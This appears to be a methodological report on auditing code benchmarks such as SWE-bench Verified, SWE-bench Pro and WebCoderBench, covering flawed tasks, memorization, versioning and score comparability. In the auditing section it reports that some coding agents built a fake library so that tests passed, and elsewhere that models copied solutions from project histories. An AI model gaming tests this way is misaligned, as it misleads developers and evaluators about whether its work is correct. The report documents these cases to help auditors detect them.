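An important limitation for code benchmarks is that the method can't detect a completely impossible task, because every model fails it and there is no pattern of passes and failures to analyse. The method also needs many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, whereas WebCoderBench tested 12 models and two agents.

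A sound task can also look suspicious if it depends on a different ability from the rest. For example, strong coding models asked for a very plain page might add so many features that weaker models do better. Deleting every suspicious task without reading it would remove many of the tasks on which weaker models beat stronger ones, so the remaining results would agree with the existing ranking more than they should.

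### Analyses to run before and after filtering

A builder can learn most of what matters from six analyses, and only the first is likely to need new model runs.

1. **Score the removed tasks.** Run the same models with the same settings on about 200 randomly chosen removed tasks that the grader can handle, and report the scores by reason for removal. Give separate scores for the tasks that a second reviewer considers sound.
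2. **Compare like with like.** Compare scores before and after filtering within bands of difficulty, request length and subject.
3. **Remove tasks at random.** Delete the same number of tasks at random, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the ranking changes as much as it did with the filter.
4. **Test the changes of rank.** Use McNemar's test on each pair of models that swapped places, both before and after filtering.
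5. **Vary the filter.** Recalculate the ranking with a stricter and a more lenient version, such as removal on any single objection and removal by majority vote.
6. **Leave each model out.** If model results influenced the filter, repeat the selection without the results of each model in turn, and see whether that model's rank improves.

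## Auditing the published set and keeping results comparable

Some flaws in a benchmark show up only after strong models have tried the tasks, so builders need to keep checking after publication. But each correction makes old scores harder to compare with new ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every problem they reported.

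The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), although OpenAI's original reviewers had passed every one in 2024. In 49 tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the request didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the request didn't mention. The other seven had assorted problems.

One task, pylint-4551, leaves out a detail that its tests require. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. The user couldn't have mentioned the name because the function didn't exist yet. If a model chooses another name or doesn't create a separate function, the import fails and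 the tests never run.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover faults that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, such as when *n* is 5, *a* is 17 × 17 and *p* is 17. The official fix dealt with this report and two others, and the tests cover all three. The task description includes only the first report, and OpenAI found that models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

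The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 struggled with them. Tests that reject correct code are one reason a model struggles, so they should be much rarer among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. For the full set, the audit establishes only a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%. Even that is well above the 5% to 10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on Epoch's own runs of the benchmark.

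Estimating the full rate would require a random sample of the other 362 tasks. If reviewers checked 60 of these and found three flawed, the best estimate would be about 18 flawed tasks among the 362, and about 100 (20%) in the whole benchmark. Most of the flaws in that group would probably be of the opposite kind, such as tests too weak to catch wrong code, which an audit of failures would miss.

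### Passing a flawed task from memory

The highest possible score would be 83.6% if no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, but models do pass some of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible.

In one task, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2", and its solution included the parameter. The code in the task dates from before the parameter existed, so a developer working on it at the time could not have known the name. GPT-5.2 passed because its training data covered a later version of Django.

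A good model can pass a sound task without memory, though memory can help. On a badly flawed task, memory may be the only dependable way to pass, so flawed tasks increase the advantage of a model that has seen the answers. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months. Memory could therefore have a large enough effect to matter, but it doesn't necessarily explain the improvement, because GPT-5.2 may have passed some of these tasks by guessing well and earlier models may have passed some too.

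OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the request and the fix when given only a task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 was given the official fix and could have revealed hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for hints and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized.

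After removing flawed tasks from the score, a benchmark builder can keep a few to test whether a model has memorized them. The best ones for this require something nobody could guess, such as the long deprecation message in scikit-learn-14520. `get_annotation` is a poor choice because a model could guess such a natural name for a function that gets an annotation.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose builders had added requirements to each request so that the hidden tests would be fair. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of an audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

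An automated filter examined the requests, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents examined each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and had to form their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

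Unlike the 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole benchmark. It is probably a little low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two audits also can't show that SWE-bench Pro was worse than SWE-bench Verified, even though 30% is nearly twice 16.4%. The first audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, while reviewers in the second also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

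The engineers and the agents disagreed most about those weak tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Overall, the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

OpenAI had also renamed its categories. The "wide" tests category from February became "underspecified prompts" in July. Either name fits the SymPy task, because its tests require behavior that the request doesn't specify. Anyone comparing category counts from the two audits needs to know about the change.

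Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings on both benchmarks without an audit trail, and those on SWE-bench Pro without a label for each task. The criticism is fair, because nobody can remove 200 broken tasks without knowing which ones they are. *One to More, More to One* (2026) shows the practical effect when it describes Pro-618, a subset of SWE-bench Pro that leaves out only tasks with published evidence of a fault.

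| Reason for leaving the task out | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A public audit found checkable evidence that the request was unclear or allowed several answers | 83 |
| Models from two families judged the request underspecified in the same audit | 26 |
| The official fix failed when graded again | 3 |
| OpenAI's audit showed that the request and the tests didn't match | 1 |

OpenAI's audit found at least 200 broken tasks but is the listed reason for removing only one. It may also have supported some of the other removals, since each task appears in only one row.

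### Corrected versions of SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, released a corrected version with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. In 247 of these, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment, such as a script that ran the tests for an entire repository and could run out of memory. Another 21 had miscellaneous faults. The remaining 212, which mainly had unclear requests or unfair tests, make up 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although they may not be the same tasks.

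Under Dan and colleagues' rule for repairs, if the official fix adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the request must state that behaviour, but not how to implement it. The engineers did not change a test to match a request. If the test was wrong, they discarded the task. They also discarded 33 tasks because the tests were too weak. In one, a model could pass by writing a cache (a store of recently used data) that never stored anything.

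A repaired request went into the new version only after an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had solved it from the new text. This is a good check on a rewrite, because the person who repairs a request knows what the tests require and may think the new wording is clearer than it is.

Automated audits had flagged 200 tasks (by coincidence the same number as OpenAI's pipeline), and the engineers found that the flags on 45 of them were wrong. Most of the wrong flags were for requests that supposedly gave away the solution. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

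SWE-Bench Pro Verified is another, separate corrected set. According to Dan and colleagues, its builders refined 102 tasks and blocked access to sites that host code. With those sites blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. A score on "SWE-bench Pro" could now come from the original benchmark, the official second version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified or Pro-618.

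### How to audit a published benchmark

An audit should start with the tasks that strong models fail and those they pass suspiciously. A pass is suspicious if the solution contains a name or message that wasn't in the request, if weak models pass the task but strong ones fail it, or if the agent looked up the repository online. Dan and colleagues found that some agents made a fake software library when they couldn't download the real one. The original grader ran in the same environment as the agent, so the fake library was still there and the tests passed. When the team applied only the submitted changes to a clean copy of the project, those solutions failed.

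The auditor should add a random sample of the remaining tasks. Without one, nobody can estimate how many flaws are left.

Reviewers should then back up each reported flaw with something others can run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this rule to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training coding agents. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write a different fix that the test rejected. The paper found that tests rejected a reasonable solution in 1,091 tasks, or 48%.

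Running the code proves that a test rejects a particular fix, but somebody still has to decide whether the fix is reasonable. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude and GPT models made that decision. They reviewed and debated each other's examples on 374 tasks, usually because their ratings differed or were uncertain, and this cleared 171 tasks. Both upheld 963 of the final 1,091 findings, and only one upheld the other 128. A benchmark builder should have people check contested findings like these first.

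Repaired tasks need the same scrutiny. The SWE-Gym auditors accepted a repaired task only if it passed the full audit again and two models agreed that the new text didn't reveal the solution. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded, so a builder who plans to repair every flawed task should expect to discard many.

The builder should publish the corrections as a new numbered version, re-score the models on it and keep the old version available. Running a few older models on both versions shows readers roughly how the scores compare.

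### How the same name can refer to different tests

Small corrections to a benchmark can make scores incomparable without anyone noticing. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues removed some tests from SWE-bench Pro, including outdated ones that required the year to be 2025. A correct solution could presumably have passed such a test in December 2025 and failed it in January 2026. Their project page mentioned the change but listed no numbered releases, so readers comparing two scores labelled "SWE-bench Pro" couldn't tell which tests each score was based on.

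*TestJack* records this better, listing the exact revision of the SWE-bench Pro data and version of the grading code. Both are needed because either can change without the other.

The software that runs the model, often called a scaffold, also affects scores. It gives the model its tools and determines when it has to stop. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It called the new setup version 2.0.0, retested key models and left older results off its default chart. It used smaller version increments for later changes that it didn't expect to affect scores.

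*Coding Agents Have Converged* shows how large these differences can be in the public SWE-bench Verified results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 points. Different teams built the scaffolds at different times, so some of that range reflects how much work each team put in. In a more controlled comparison on the new SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds each. Two of the models varied by less than 2 points, but the third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

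Rules about unfinished runs can also change how models rank. On the new SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 tasks. The grader scored whatever code Gemini had written by then, and 65 of those attempts passed. Gemini scored 94.9%, which put it seventh. If the 13 failed attempts had counted as missing, its score would have been 96.8%, enough for fifth place if no other score changed. Either rule is defensible, but the builder has to choose one before seeing the results and apply it to every model.

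An index that combines several benchmarks can hide an even bigger change. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis had good reason to switch, since some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. But a reader comparing Codex's scores from May and July could easily have concluded that Codex had improved.

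### Scores on different subsets

Companies don't always run every task in a benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. Some need network access, for example, and others need software versions that conflict. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though later Anthropic releases used all 500.

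OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gives GPT-5's score as 74.9%. Simple arithmetic shows how far that could be from its score on the full benchmark. If a model scores *s* on *m* of *n* tasks, its score on all *n* must lie between

*s* × *m* / *n* and (*s* × *m* + *n* − *m*) / *n*.

GPT-5 passed the equivalent of about 357.3 of its 477 tasks. (The fraction may mean that the score is an average over several runs.) Its score on all 500 would therefore be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it passed them all.

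The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of the range. If GPT-5 solved the 23 missing tasks half as often as the others, it would score 73.2%. But the range is 4.6 points wide, so another model that scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks could be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

The range for Epoch's 16 missing tasks is 3.2 points. Epoch AI argues that the real effect is much smaller, because at least one model in an earlier set of runs had solved 11 of the 16. It also calculated that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. This is good evidence that the exclusions are harmless for GPT-5 Mini, and they are probably harmless for most other models.

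It is best to compare models only on tasks that both attempted. For example, if model A ran 477 tasks and model B ran all 500, the comparison would use only those 477.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 358 of 477 (75.1%) | 370 of 500 (74.0%) |
| Score on the 477 shared tasks | 358 (75.1%) | 361 (75.7%) |
| Score on the other 23 tasks | Not run | 9 (39.1%) |

Model A has the higher published score, but model B did better on the tasks they share. Model A leads only because its score leaves out 23 tasks on which model B did poorly. Model B's lead of three tasks on the 477 shared tasks is too small to show that it is better, and McNemar's test on those tasks would confirm this.

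This comparison needs a pass or fail result for each task, not only a total. The SWE-bench team publishes these results, which made the analysis in *Coding Agents Have Converged* possible. The analysis still had to leave out ten of the 22 submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal because they included only the number of tasks solved.

Scores on shared tasks can still be biased. If a company excludes tasks after seeing that its model failed them, the shared set will favour that model. Before testing any model, the company should choose its exclusions by checking whether the official fix passes on its computers.

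### WebCoderBench's closed data and relative scores

Nobody outside WebCoderBench's team can audit it in this way. Liu and colleagues say they can't legally release their requests or grading code because the requests come from real users. They add that keeping the benchmark closed prevents models from training on the tasks and developers from gaming the grader.

Both reasons are good. Models can memorize public tasks, as some did with SWE-bench fixes. But both of OpenAI's audits depended on public tasks, and so did Scale AI's corrections if OpenAI's findings helped to prompt them. If a WebCoderBench checklist contains an unfair entry, no outsider will find it. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent leaks either, since testing a commercial model means sending the requests to the company that runs it.

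Liu and colleagues plan to prepare a second set of requests that they can publish. That would let others check the grading and see whether the models rank in the same order. In the meantime, they could release each model's results for each request under an anonymous number. They could also let an independent reviewer see a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

Each model's WebCoderBench score also depends on the other models tested, because scores count standard deviations above or below the average result. A score of zero is therefore roughly the average of the models in the study. Liu and colleagues score this way to put very different measures on the same scale before combining them with weights from a survey.

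GPT-4o, the weakest model, scored −38.65% and pulled the average down. If Liu and colleagues dropped it and recalculated, every other model's score would fall by about 3 points, assuming the standard deviations stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro would go from 0.27%, just above average, to nearly 3 points below it.

The standard deviations would change too, which could alter the ranking. Suppose model A beats model B by 2 points on one measure and loses by 2.2 points on another. If the measures have equal weight and both have a standard deviation of 20, model B is slightly ahead overall. Removing a very weak model might reduce the first standard deviation to 15 and leave the second unchanged. Model A's lead on the first measure would then be worth 0.13 standard deviations, and model B's lead on the second would still be worth 0.11. Model A would move ahead even though neither model's scores had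 changed.

This problem will matter because Liu and colleagues intend to keep updating their leaderboard. They could fix it by using the averages and standard deviations from the first release for every later model. Readers can already partly avoid it by looking at the paper's raw scores for the 24 measures.

The two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent, are harder to compare with the 12 ordinary models because they attempted fewer requests. Someone had to type each request into the agents' websites by hand, so Liu and colleagues tested them on only 165 randomly chosen requests, while the ordinary models attempted all 1,572. Manus ranks fifth with 5.24% and MiniMax Agent sixth with 4.43%.

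Under the same rough assumptions as for the vague requests, a score based on 165 requests has a standard error of about 2 points, so Manus's true rank could be anywhere from third to seventh. Liu and colleagues note that MiniMax Agent scored lower than MiniMax-M2, the model it is based on, and suggest that the agent's extra abilities lowered its score. The 3.5-point gap could well be due to chance or to the choice of requests. Liu and colleagues already have the 12 models' results on those 165 requests, so they could compare all 14 systems on the same tasks without running anything again.

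### What to report

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants it to apply to companies' private benchmarks as well. His example is OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI didn't publish what the tasks were or how it had checked them, so the score is of little use to anyone else.

Even well-known papers leave out basic details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on how much they disclosed and found that the original SWE-bench paper scored unexpectedly low. The SWE-bench paper names the models and says that each had one attempt per task, for example, but doesn't give the cost of running them.

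For a filtered code benchmark, the builder should report at least the following.

| Item | What to include | A useful example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where and when the requests were collected, and any earlier filtering | WebCoderBench's random sample from one week of traffic |
| Removals | The number for each reason, including overlaps | Pro-618's table and list of excluded tasks |
| Examples | Requests kept and removed under each rule, especially borderline ones | WebCoderBench's guidelines |
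| Label agreement | Reviewers per task, their agreement, and how they settled disputes | The SWE-Gym audit's confirmed and contested findings |
| Version | The data revision, the grader version and a list of changes | *TestJack*'s record for SWE-bench Pro |
| Tasks run | The number attempted, why any are missing, and the rule for unfinished runs | Epoch AI's explanation of its 484 tasks |
| System tested | The model, its settings, the scaffold and the time limit | The results for the new SWE-bench Pro |
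| Contested tasks | Scores with and without them | The two scores that Ganhotra recommends |

The last item is easy to produce and often informative. If a model passes 400 of 450 undisputed tasks and 20 of 50 contested ones, it scores 84.0% with the contested tasks and 88.9% without them. Readers who disagree with the filter can then use the other figure.

A builder with private data can complete the whole table without publishing any user's request, as long as the examples are paraphrased.
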